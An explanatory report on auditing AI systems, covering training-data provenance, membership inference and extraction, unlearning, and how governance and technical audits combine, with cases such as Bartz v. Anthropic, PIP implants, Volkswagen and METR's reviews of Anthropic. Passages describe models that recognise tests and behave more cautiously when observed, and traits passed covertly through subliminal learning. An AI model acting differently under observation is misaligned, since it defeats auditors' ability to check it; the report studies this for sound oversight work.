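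Agents with internet access create a related problem, since they can find the answers during the test. NIST, the US standards institute, calls it solution contamination when an agent uses information it would not have in the real situation that the test imitates. An auditor can cut off the internet or block particular sites, but the test then no longer reflects the normal work of an agent that needs the internet. Keeping the connection and reading the logs is more realistic, though NIST warns that its own reviews of such logs may miss some cases.

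### A tested model that differs from the deployed one

In April 2025 Meta advertised that its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, ranked second on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The ranking was for an experimental version that Meta had adapted for conversation. When LMArena added the version that the public could download, it ranked 32nd. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but many readers thought the ranking applied to the released model.

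Companies that host another developer's model can also substitute a different version. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin compared answers from companies that offered Meta's open models as a service with answers from the original weights. At 11 of 31 services, the answers differed by more than chance would explain. The companies may have compressed the models to save money or changed their settings. The test detects a difference but does not identify its cause or show whether it makes the service worse.

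Testers sometimes choose a version with weaker safeguards than the released product. Axios reports that AISI had turned off the safety filters for hacking requests in its 2026 tests. OpenAI and Anthropic also relaxed some safeguards when they tested each other's models in 2025, as Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* explains. This is a sensible way to find out what a model could do if its safeguards failed. But the rates measured this way do not apply to the product with its filters on, and testers should say so next to the figures.

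If the developer cooperates, the auditor can compare hashes of the weights, but the prompt, filters and router need their own checks. Without cooperation, the auditor can buy access through an ordinary account, repeat some of the queries after release and compare the answers statistically. The developer could recognise the auditor's account or queries and treat them differently, so it helps to spread the queries over several accounts and mix them with ordinary requests. Legitimate updates will also change the answers, so the auditor then has to ask the developer what changed.

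## Why the sourcing of training data must be examined upstream

An auditor who queries a system learns how it behaves, but not how the developer got the data behind it. The argument for checking this at the developer, before a model exists, has four premises:

1. Some wrongs lie in how a developer obtained its data, whatever the model later produces.
2. The source of the data often cannot be worked out from the finished model.
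3. Repairing a model after training is costly or incomplete.
4. The developer controls this stage, and later parties do not.

A premise can hold for one risk and fail for another. Copyright, privacy, illegal content, tampering and bias therefore need separate answers.

### Wrongs in how data was obtained

The clearest evidence for the first premise comes from the ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), a lawsuit that three authors brought in federal court in northern California. The ruling describes how Anthropic built a library of books. In early 2021 a co-founder downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. Anthropic took at least five million more copies from the pirate site Library Genesis in June 2021, and at least two million from Pirate Library Mirror, another pirate site, in July 2022. From 2024 it also bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned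 the pages and threw the paper away. Its engineers chose different sets of books from this library to train different models.

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup considered each of these acts separately under fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's permission. He ruled that training the models was fair use, and so was scanning the purchased books, because each digital copy replaced a paper one. But he ruled that keeping the pirated copies in a permanent library was not fair use. Anthropic had kept them even after deciding not to train on them.

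Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, and another judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The settlement pays about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) calls it the largest known settlement of an American copyright case.

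An auditor who tested Claude's outputs in 2024 would probably have reported no violation, and would have been right about the outputs. The authors never alleged that Claude had given a user an infringing copy of their work, and the judge noted that filters stood between users and the model.

A more determined tester might have extracted more text. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering long parts of copyrighted books from four commercial models. But even a chatbot that recited a whole book would not have revealed the piracy, because a pirated copy contains the same words as a paid one. Anthropic had pirated at least two books by each of the three authors and later bought printed copies of the same books. Some other pirated books were never used to train any model, so no test of a model could have found them.

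An auditor inside the company would have had much more evidence. Anthropic had downloaded catalogues of the two largest pirate collections, with titles, authors and ISBNs, and it had a spreadsheet showing which data went into which model. Its chief executive had written about avoiding the "legal/practice/business slog" of buying books. An auditor who compared the catalogues with the company's purchase records would have found millions of books that the company had not paid for.

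The ruling comes from one trial judge, and the settlement ended the case before an appeals court could review it. Other courts may decide that training itself infringes copyright, which would make records of a developer's training data more important. The premise extends beyond copyright to personal data a company had no right to collect and images illegal to possess. It does not apply to wrongs that consist of what a system says or does, such as bad medical advice.

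### What a finished model reveals about its data

#### Membership inference

Membership inference means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training set. Models tend to predict text they were trained on better than new text. A tester therefore measures the model's loss on the text, a number that falls as prediction improves, and guesses that it was in the training set if the loss is low enough. But a standard contract has a low loss even if the model never saw it, because much of its wording is predictable. The tester therefore needs to know how low the loss would be if the model had never seen the text.

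Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, explain why outsiders cannot find this out. The false-positive rate is the probability of accusing a developer that did not use the text:

false-positive rate = P(test says "used" | model trained without the text)

To measure how often a test falsely accuses a model of having been trained on a text, the tester would have to train the model repeatedly without that text and count the false accusations. Outsiders cannot do this because they do not know what else was in the training set and could not afford to train a large commercial model even once.

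Testers have tried to avoid this by using texts that the developer cannot have had, such as those published after the developer stopped collecting data. These texts differ from older ones in other ways, for instance by mentioning recent events, so the test may only be detecting their age. Unpublished drafts of the same article are a closer match. However, once the final version appears, other people quote and discuss it, and the model may have learned its wording from them.

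A test for whether a book was used in training can produce mostly false accusations even if its false-positive rate is low. If a publisher tests 100,000 books, of which the developer used 1,000, a test that catches 10% of the used books and wrongly flags 1% of the others will make 100 correct accusations and 990 false ones, so about 91% of its accusations will be wrong.

Better tests exist, but they are still weak. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) tested language models of up to a billion parameters and trained the comparison models that outsiders usually lack. In practical settings, their test had an AUC below 0.7, where AUC is the probability that the test ranks a text from the training set above one from outside it. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect test 1.

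Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, imagine an auditor presenting a membership inference test in court. The company could discredit the auditor by showing that the test also flags similar texts the company never used. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, propose a way to limit the expected share of false accusations. This is useful in a laboratory, where researchers know what was in the training set, but an outsider examining a secret training set would still have trouble finding suitable comparison texts.

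Owners can get much stronger evidence if they prepare for it. Suppose a newspaper adds a random nine-digit number to an article before publishing it. Later it ranks all billion possible numbers by the model's loss. If the model was trained without the article, the real number is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so

P(real number is among the k lowest of N) ≤ k / N

If the real number is among the lowest 1,000, the false-positive rate is at most 1,000 in a billion, or one in a million. Zhang and colleagues also accept watermarks and the extraction of long passages as sound evidence. But very little of the text developers have already collected contains such a number or watermark.

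#### Extraction

The best objection to the second premise is that extraction can sometimes prove that a developer used a particular work. In extraction, a tester gets a model to reproduce its training text. If the passage is long enough, the match cannot plausibly be a coincidence.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They gave a model 50 tokens (words or parts of words) from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%. This standard is demanding because even a model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would reproduce the passage with a probability of only 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

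Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter book, but most of the models tested had not memorised most of the books. So an author who finds that a model cannot reproduce their book has learned little about whether the developer trained on it.

Short matches are also poor evidence that a model has memorised a text. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, gives the usual minimum as 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words. Cooper criticises a paper that reported models reproducing up to 85–90% of a book, because it counted matches of only five words and its prompts contained detailed summaries of the passages. People involved in copyright lawsuits, or considering them, had asked Cooper about citing that paper.

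#### Traits that pass through unrelated data

An auditor who has the whole dataset may still need to know where it came from. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data. In one experiment, they told a "teacher" model to love owls and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They removed everything except the numbers, then trained a "student" copy of the same base model on the lists. The student became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. In other experiments, misaligned teachers passed on harmful tendencies.

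van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect in a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family. When it learned from ordinary number lists, it named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers. When the lists came from a teacher told to favour Trump, it did so in about 78%. Inspecting the numbers would not have helped much. In a check on lists from a teacher that loved pandas, a simple classifier could barely tell them from ordinary lists, with an AUC of 0.53.

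The effect is fragile, however. A model from the French company Mistral showed almost none of it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect disappeared when they retrained all of a model's weights instead of training a small add-on, as the earlier experiments on open models had. The effect also depended on the prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in its training, but in only 13% with no system prompt.

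According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), traits transfer most consistently between models with the same base, but they can also transfer between different models if the training questions cover a wide range of topics. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes identifying a student's acquired traits from the changes in its weights, without access to the training data, which offers some hope of detection.

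Nobody has shown how often subliminal learning affects commercial models, but a developer can easily record which model generated each batch of data and under what instructions. If that model later proves faulty, an auditor can use the record to find every model trained on its output. Research in 2025 and 2026 has also shown more generally that harmful training data can pass inspection.

The second premise is therefore true of most data but not all. Extraction can prove that a developer used some heavily memorised works, but failing to extract a work does not prove that the developer did not use it.

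### Repair after training

The surest way to remove data from a model is to delete it from the training set and train a new model. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that this is often prohibitively expensive, and that thousands of people might each ask a developer to remove their data. Retraining also may not stop a model from producing content similar to what was removed. A developer could remove every copyrighted picture of Spiderman and still have a model that draws something very like him, because models generalise from the rest of their data.

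Unlearning methods take less computation than retraining because they alter the existing model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) compared twelve of them. In one test, the methods were meant to remove hazardous knowledge about biology and hacking from Llama 3.1 8B while keeping related knowledge. Three left the model predicting the hazardous text about as well as before. Another, RMU, raised the model's perplexity on the hazardous text about 10,000-fold, meaning the model predicted that text much worse. But it also raised perplexity about 100-fold on text covering the related knowledge.

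Successful unlearning may not last either. According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), studies consistently show that a little further training on some of the removed material, or on something related, can bring much of the knowledge back.

Removing data before training has worked better than adding safeguards afterwards, at least for dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out biology text that could help someone make a weapon, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on the removed subject, more than ten times as many as models with safeguards added after training. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models could still use dangerous information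 if somebody put it in the prompt. The experiment filtered data by content rather than ownership, but it shows that the best time to remove a document is before training.

#### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of more than 5.85 billion links to images, with captions, which developers used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. The German non-profit LAION compiled it from a public index of the web. In December 2023 researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material in it, of which outside organisations had confirmed 1,008, according to 404 Media. LAION said it had developed its own filters to remove illegal content before publishing the list.

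LAION took the dataset offline and asked users to delete their copies, as heise online's *RE-LAION-5B* reports. Eight months later, LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, having removed 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations. The cleaned version did not change the models that developers had already trained, and LAION could not make anyone delete an old copy.

The case also shows the limits of sampling. The 2,236 links made up about one in every 2.6 million entries. A random sample of 3,000 entries would have had roughly a 0.1% chance of including even one, and an auditor would have needed to sample nearly eight million for a 95% chance. Comparing every entry with the hashes of known abuse images is far better, and it spares people from looking at them. This method finds only images already identified, so the dataset may have contained more links to abuse images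 than were removed.

#### When later remedies are good enough

Output filters are a reasonable answer to some of these problems. Anthropic's filters apparently kept Claude from giving users infringing copies, and a filter can stop a chatbot from repeating a phone number. But a filter does not make it lawful to keep a pirated book or an illegal image. And if a developer publishes a model's weights, users can run the model without the filters.

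Compensation can also repair some of the damage from copyright infringement. Authors in the Anthropic case received payment, even if many would have preferred to be asked first. The third premise is therefore weaker for copyright than for abuse images or leaked medical records, where no payment undoes the harm.

### Who controls the data

The developer decides what training data to collect, keep and discard, and a company that builds on the finished model usually has no say. Even people with legal powers can struggle to find out what the developer did. When authors sued Anthropic, it gave their lawyers a spreadsheet showing what went into its models, then took it back, and the two sides were still arguing over it when the District Court ruled. A hospital buying a chatbot would have much less power to obtain such records.

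Many developers, however, use data that someone else collected. A small company may use LAION's links or start from another organisation's model. It can decide whether to use them, but it cannot change how the data was gathered. An auditor then has to trace the data to the organisation that collected it, as an auditor of a clothing company might visit a supplier's factory. AstraZeneca's auditors could not fully do this for purchased systems. LAION was easier to audit than a secretive company because the Stanford researchers could examine its list of links without asking permission.

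Scale is a more serious difficulty, because nobody can establish who owns every sentence in billions of web pages. But a developer can record, mostly automatically, which website each page came from, when its software collected the page and what the site's rules were that day. Given the size of the web, a developer can't be expected to know who wrote every forum post, but it should be able to say where five million books came from.

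Examining training data upstream can include a technology audit of the dataset's contents and a governance audit of the developer's permission to use them. The argument for going upstream applies to both because it is about when and where to look.

### Which risks need an upstream audit

The case for auditing upstream is strong for most of these risks, but for different reasons.

| Risk | What tests of the finished model can show | What an upstream audit can add | How strong the case is |
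|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Long passages from some memorised works | Which copy the developer used, and whether it paid | Strong for piracy, weaker for copying in outputs |
| Privacy | Some of the personal details that the model reveals | Whether the developer had a right to collect them and honoured deletion requests | Strong |
| Illegal content | Whether the model can produce similar material | Whether the developer's data contains the material or links to it | Very strong |
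| Tampering | Some of the resulting faults | Who supplied or generated each batch | Strong, though good records cannot prove that data is harmless |
| Bias | Differences in results between groups | Possible causes, such as missing groups | Weak as a substitute for testing |

The case for checking training data at the source is strongest for illegal images, because possessing them can be a crime and the people in them have already been harmed. A tester who tries to make a model produce such images may also be breaking the law.

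Bias is the weakest reason to examine training data at the source. Biased data does not always make a model biased, as Mökander and colleagues note, so an auditor should first measure the model's results for different groups. If the results differ, the data may help explain why. For example, if a speech-recognition system often misunderstands Scottish speakers, it is worth checking whether the developer collected any Scottish recordings.

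### How to audit sourcing

The auditor begins with the acquisition logs, which should record what the developer obtained, when and from whom, and who approved it. To find unlogged downloads, the auditor lists the large collections in the developer's storage, including those never used for training, and checks whether each one is in the logs. Download records and invoices provide a further check.

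The auditor next checks what entitles the developer to use each source, which may be a purchase, a licence, a legal exception or the consent of the people concerned. The auditor should read the original terms, because the summary on a download page is often wrong.

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers and lawyers, traced the licences of more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023. It found that popular hosting sites gave no licence for more than 70% of the datasets, and that more than half of the licences they did give were wrong. In a 2024 study of nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets, the group found that fewer than a third had restrictive licences, although over 80% of the content came from sources that restricted commercial use. These figures describe public datasets of that time and may not apply to what a large developer uses today, but they show that an auditor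 has to check the terms of a dataset's sources as well as its licence.

For web pages, the auditor should check the crawler, the software that collected them. Many sites have a file called robots.txt that lists pages crawlers are asked not to visit. The auditor compares the crawler's log with the version of this file from the day of the visit, looking for pages the crawler should have skipped. The date matters because sites change their rules. In another 2024 study, the Data Provenance Initiative found that more than a quarter of the most important and actively maintained sources in one widely used web dataset had barred AI crawlers within about a year. Even if robots.txt doesn't restrict a page, copyright or privacy law may still prevent the developer from copying it.

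Supplier contracts should state where the supplier got the data and let the developer or its auditor verify this. A promise to pay the developer's legal costs is useful to the developer but does not show that the data was lawfully sourced. If another model generated the data, the record should identify that model, its version and the instructions it was given.

The auditor then takes the exclusion lists, which may contain websites that have opted out, people who have asked for deletion and hashes of illegal images. Because having a list proves little, the auditor searches the final training files for its entries, including copies from other websites. An excluded newspaper's article may still be in the files if a blog copied it.

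Auditors should check deletion records with similar care, because a company may hold many copies of the same book. The District Court described how Anthropic made a working copy of each selected book, then a cleaned copy, then a version converted into numbers, which it copied repeatedly during training. Anthropic said it would be impractical even to estimate the total number of copies. An auditor who confirms that a company deleted a book from its main library should also look in old training sets and backups. The deletion record should list the models already trained on the book, since deleting the files does not change those models.

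Finally, the auditor draws documents at random from the finished training set and traces each one back to its source. For a news article, the auditor looks for the crawler's entry, the website's rules on that date and the result of the exclusion check. If the auditor traces 300 documents without a failure, they can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the set is untraceable. In a set of ten billion documents, that could still be 100 million. The auditor should therefore sample each source separately and check every file from a small, risky source. It also helps to search the training files for a source that the company rejected.

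A clean trace shows that the documents match the records, but the records may still be wrong, for instance if a supplier sold a licence to photographs it did not own. For expensive or sensitive sources, the auditor can contact some of the original owners.

### What developers have to disclose

The European Union and California require developers to publish some of this information. Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Providers of older models have until August 2027. In the European Commission's template, providers must name the large public datasets and crawlers they used, give the period when the crawlers collected data, state whether they used licensed, user or synthetic data, and describe how they dealt with copyright opt-outs and illegal content. They must also list the top 10%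 of the websites they scraped, by amount of content, though smaller companies can list fewer.

California's AB 2013 took effect in January 2026 and requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover, among other things, the sources or owners of the datasets, when the developer collected them, whether it bought or licensed them, and whether they include copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data.

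Both are useful to a newspaper that wants to know whether a developer scraped its website, but neither is an audit, because the developer writes its own summary and neither law requires an independent person to check it against the records before publication. An author also cannot learn from a summary whether the developer used a particular book.

Under California's rule, a company with a library like Anthropic's could truthfully say that its data included copyrighted books and that it had bought some of them, without disclosing that it had pirated others. Both laws also cover only data used for training, so neither summary would have to include a pirated book that the company kept but never trained on, even though the judge ruled against keeping such books. An auditor can still compare the websites listed in a summary with the crawler's logs, and the stated purchases with the invoices.

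## What each kind of audit misses alone, and how the two are joined

An auditor needs both the developer's contracts and the files to trace training data, and many other AI risks call for the same combination. In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) want auditors to examine the development process as well as the finished product. They compare AI with medicines and nuclear power, whose safety nobody can judge from the end result alone.

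Both audits are needed because some failures, such as OpenAI's exit agreements, show only in the organisation, and others, such as GPT-4o's flattery, show only in the system. Two teams could look for these separately, in different years, but the audits should be joined because each depends on facts that the other establishes. A tester who finds that a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests assumes that the company sells this version with these filters, which only release records and the live configuration can confirm. A governance auditor who reads that a committee approved a release because of a 99% refusal rate assumes that the rate is correct, and has to rerun the test to check it.

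According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a problem of this sort, an eleven-month gap in its classifiers (the software that flags dangerous requests) that it had not noticed earlier. A tester can accurately measure how well a classifier works without learning whether it runs everywhere it should. If a company sends a known dangerous request through every route to its models once a day and assigns someone to read the results, a gap in coverage should last about a day.

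### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants. EU law required it to get approval from a notified body, a certifier that a member state has authorised, and PIP used the German company TÜV Rheinland. TÜV assessed PIP's quality system and its design file, which specified a medical-grade silicone gel. For years PIP filled many of its implants with a cheaper gel that nobody had approved. Around 300,000 women received PIP implants.

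TÜV made eight visits to PIP between November 1998 and January 2008, all announced in advance, according to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. TÜV never examined PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that he had instructed staff to hide the truth from TÜV. French inspectors found the unapproved gel in March 2010, after surgeons reported many ruptures. A French court convicted Mas of fraud in 2013.

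The missing technology audit would have been simple. Someone would have had to take implants from a warehouse or hospital, without letting PIP choose them, and compare their gel with the approved gel. If half of the implants contained the wrong gel, a random sample of four would have had a 94% chance (1 − 0.5^4) of including at least one of them.

A more sceptical governance audit could also have caught the fraud. Suppose PIP made 100,000 implants in a year and used 300 grams of gel in each. It would have needed 30 tonnes of the approved gel, so invoices for only ten tonnes would have shown that it was using another gel.

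The Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records, though they had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. The EU's newer medical device regulation requires unannounced visits at least once every five years, with tests of samples.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

In the Volkswagen case, regulators tested the cars themselves, and the cars passed. Software in the cars detected laboratory tests from signals such as steering wheel position, and turned the emission controls up during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency, which made the case public in September 2015. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

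An audit of the organisation would have had to start with an engineering problem. When Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017, it admitted that staff had realised around 2006 that they could not design a diesel engine that met the stricter American emissions limits and still appealed to customers. An auditor could have asked how the engineers resolved this conflict, who approved the software, and why it detected whether the car was in a laboratory. People deceiving a regulator would probably have lied to an auditor too, so the code and its change records would have been better evidence than interviews.

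A better technology test exposed Volkswagen. Researchers at West Virginia University fitted cars with portable instruments and measured their emissions on ordinary roads. The EU has required road tests for new car models since 2017.

In both cases, a more demanding audit of the same kind found what the original had missed. Inspectors on PIP's premises discovered the gel, and a road test revealed Volkswagen's emissions. This weakens the claim that only the other kind of audit could have exposed each failure. The cases better support the narrower conclusion that auditors should check for themselves the facts the auditee has most reason to misstate, using whatever evidence is hardest to fake.

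A second audit adds most when it does not share the weaknesses of the first. Suppose each of two audits would catch a given fraud 60% of the time. If their failures are independent, at least one catches it 1 − 0.4² = 84% of the time. But if both rely on the same false document, they fail together and the second adds nothing.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

AI models are easier to audit than silicone implants in one respect, because copies of a model are identical. A single hash comparison can show whether a copy matches the audited model, while checking implants requires laboratory tests on many of them. But there is no approved composition to compare a model with to show that it is safe, as there is for implant gel, and the developer may replace the model a month after the audit.

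The Volkswagen comparison has a more important flaw. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their test-detecting software on purpose, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone deciding that it should, so an auditor who searches the developer's records for such a decision may find none. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, varied the user's identity and kept the tasks the same. Models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company, though the effects were small on average. The written reasoning of older models sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but that of newer models no longer does.

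A governance auditor could still ask whether training rewarded good behaviour mainly in situations that looked like tests, and what staff did when they noticed signs of this. Experts disagree about how to check a model's behaviour outside test conditions. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it has not detected that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that samples of real use do not help anticipate new problems. Both have a point, which is a reason to run both kinds of test and to state which one produced each result.

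### How the audits feed each other

Mökander and colleagues argue that governance, model and application audits give meaningful assurance only as parts of one coordinated procedure, in which each audit's results become inputs to the others.

Suppose a model audit finds serious errors in 2% of a model's summaries of short documents, and in 10% of its summaries of documents over 100 pages. An insurer uses the model to summarise claims, and 12% of its files are that long. If nothing else affects the errors, the insurer should expect this rate:

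0.88 × 2% + 0.12 × 10% ≈ 3%

The application auditor can use the 3% as a criterion. If the insurer's logs show serious errors in 6% of summaries, about half of those errors need another explanation, such as scanned pages that the application reads badly. If the insurer has reduced the risk by splitting long files into short parts, the error rate should be closer to 2%.

The insurer then sends examples of the errors to the developer, whose own tests may not include scanned claims. A governance auditor can sample thirty such customer reports and check whether each one reached the people who write the tests, whether they added a test, and whether the next release passed it. The governance auditor also checks whether the developer told its other customers about the 10% error rate, since an application auditor can only use limits that the developer has disclosed.

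This loop can break at several points. The insurer may have no contract that lets it share logs containing personal data, and the developer may have thousands of customers and no one assigned to read their reports. Neither problem would show up in a test of the model.

Manheim and colleagues also suggest connecting the two audits by having developers record, before training a model, what they expect it to be able to do, so that testers can later compare the result with the prediction. A model that greatly exceeds the prediction deserves more caution, because the developer understands the model less well than it thought. The comparison needs a sound test and a dated record that nobody has edited, which a governance auditor can verify.

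### Two assessments under Annex VII of the AI Act

Annex VII of the EU AI Act sets out a joint audit. It is meant mainly for biometric systems, such as face recognition, and is compulsory for them if the provider has not fully applied harmonised standards. A notified body assesses the provider's quality management system against Article 17 and examines the technical documentation to decide whether the AI system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy.

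The assessor starts with the documentation and gets further access in stages. Where relevant, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, but only as far as its task requires. It can ask the provider for further evidence or tests, and if the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself. If it has exhausted all other reasonable means of checking and found them insufficient, it can get access to the model and its parameters by making a reasoned request.

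This order works well for a system whose faults are visible in its data or error rates, but less well for a model that may have hidden behaviour. In the experiments on hidden behaviour, auditors who could only query a model often found nothing wrong with it. An assessor whose tests had found no faults would have trouble arguing that those tests were insufficient.

Annex VII has a strong remedy for bad data. If a system fails the assessment because of its training data, the provider must retrain it before applying again. After certification, the notified body audits the quality system periodically, can visit the places where the provider develops and tests the system, and may run further tests. The provider must report planned changes that could affect compliance. But the annex does not require unannounced visits or repeated tests after certification. The EU added both requirements to its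 medical device rules after the PIP scandal.

### Four levels of assurance

The Annex VII procedure ends in a certificate or a refusal. Brundage and colleagues also want readers to know how much confidence an audit deserves, and propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate it. The last column of the table shows what the definitions of these levels imply.

| Level | How the auditor works | What the audit can still miss |
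|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and speaks mainly about a particular system | Risks elsewhere in the company, and false or selective information |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at company-level risks | Facts that the company has carefully hidden |
| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer assumptions for granted, across all relevant systems and processes | Deception good enough to defeat a deep examination |
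| AAL-4 | Checks enough to rule out materially significant deception | Minor deception, and dangers that neither side has recognised |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommended it as a baseline for all the most capable AI. They proposed AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons. Brundage and colleagues asked leading companies to take part in early trials.

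AAL-2 greatly reduces the problem of abstraction errors because the auditor looks beyond a single system. It does not solve the PIP problem, because a company could still mislead the auditor by preparing false records for a visit.

Two engagements from late 2026 show roughly what deeper access costs. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to Anthropic for just over eleven weeks. That is about 1,100 hours, just over half the time AstraZeneca's audit took. Apollo Research plans to have six people at OpenAI for four months, or about 4,000 hours if they all work full time. At an assumed $200 an hour, the labour would cost about $220,000 for METR's work and $800,000 for Apollo's. Either sum is small for a leading AI developer, but few organisations have staff who can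 do the work.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, with different access each time. For the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts along with other material. The later reviews show more clearly how access affected what METR could find.

#### A conclusion without enough evidence

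Anthropic argued in a February 2026 report that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that AI could add to the danger by speeding up research substantially before automating it completely.

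METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. If it had relied on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed. The tests showed that the model lacked key abilities, and the review of the survey showed that Anthropic had reasoned badly from its own evidence. An auditor who did only the tests would have confirmed Anthropic's conclusion and missed the flawed reasoning behind it.

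#### A review based on one document

In October 2026 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026) had appeared in August. The reviewers call their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after the company commented, but changed none of its conclusions. Such a review can show whether an argument holds together, but readers must rely on Anthropic for the underlying facts.

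#### How fast Anthropic's research was moving

METR had much deeper access for two documents it published on 5 November 2026: a review of the August report's section on automated research, and a separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Testing the models was no longer a good way to measure this speedup, because they scored too highly on Anthropic's best tests of set tasks for the tests to distinguish between them. METR therefore gathered information about the company through about fifteen interviews and internal data on benchmark results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

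METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Bot Mutiny reports that METR guessed AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and that METR called this judgement substantially uncertain.

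The interviews and internal data helped investigate the cause of the acceleration, which benchmark scores alone could not show. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation. METR also warned that the acceleration might apply only to well-specified tasks that software or a language model can grade, and that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent figures look better.

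In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the report, where the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall speedup had plausibly exceeded a factor of two. METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97.

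In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Chan and Huamani quote METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

The benchmark data cannot show whether the true factor was above or below two, because the confidence interval includes values on both sides. The difference between the public and private reports is a firmer finding, since it depends on what Anthropic wrote. METR could find this difference only because it had both versions, and it needed the internal data to judge how much the difference mattered.

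#### What Anthropic redacted

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

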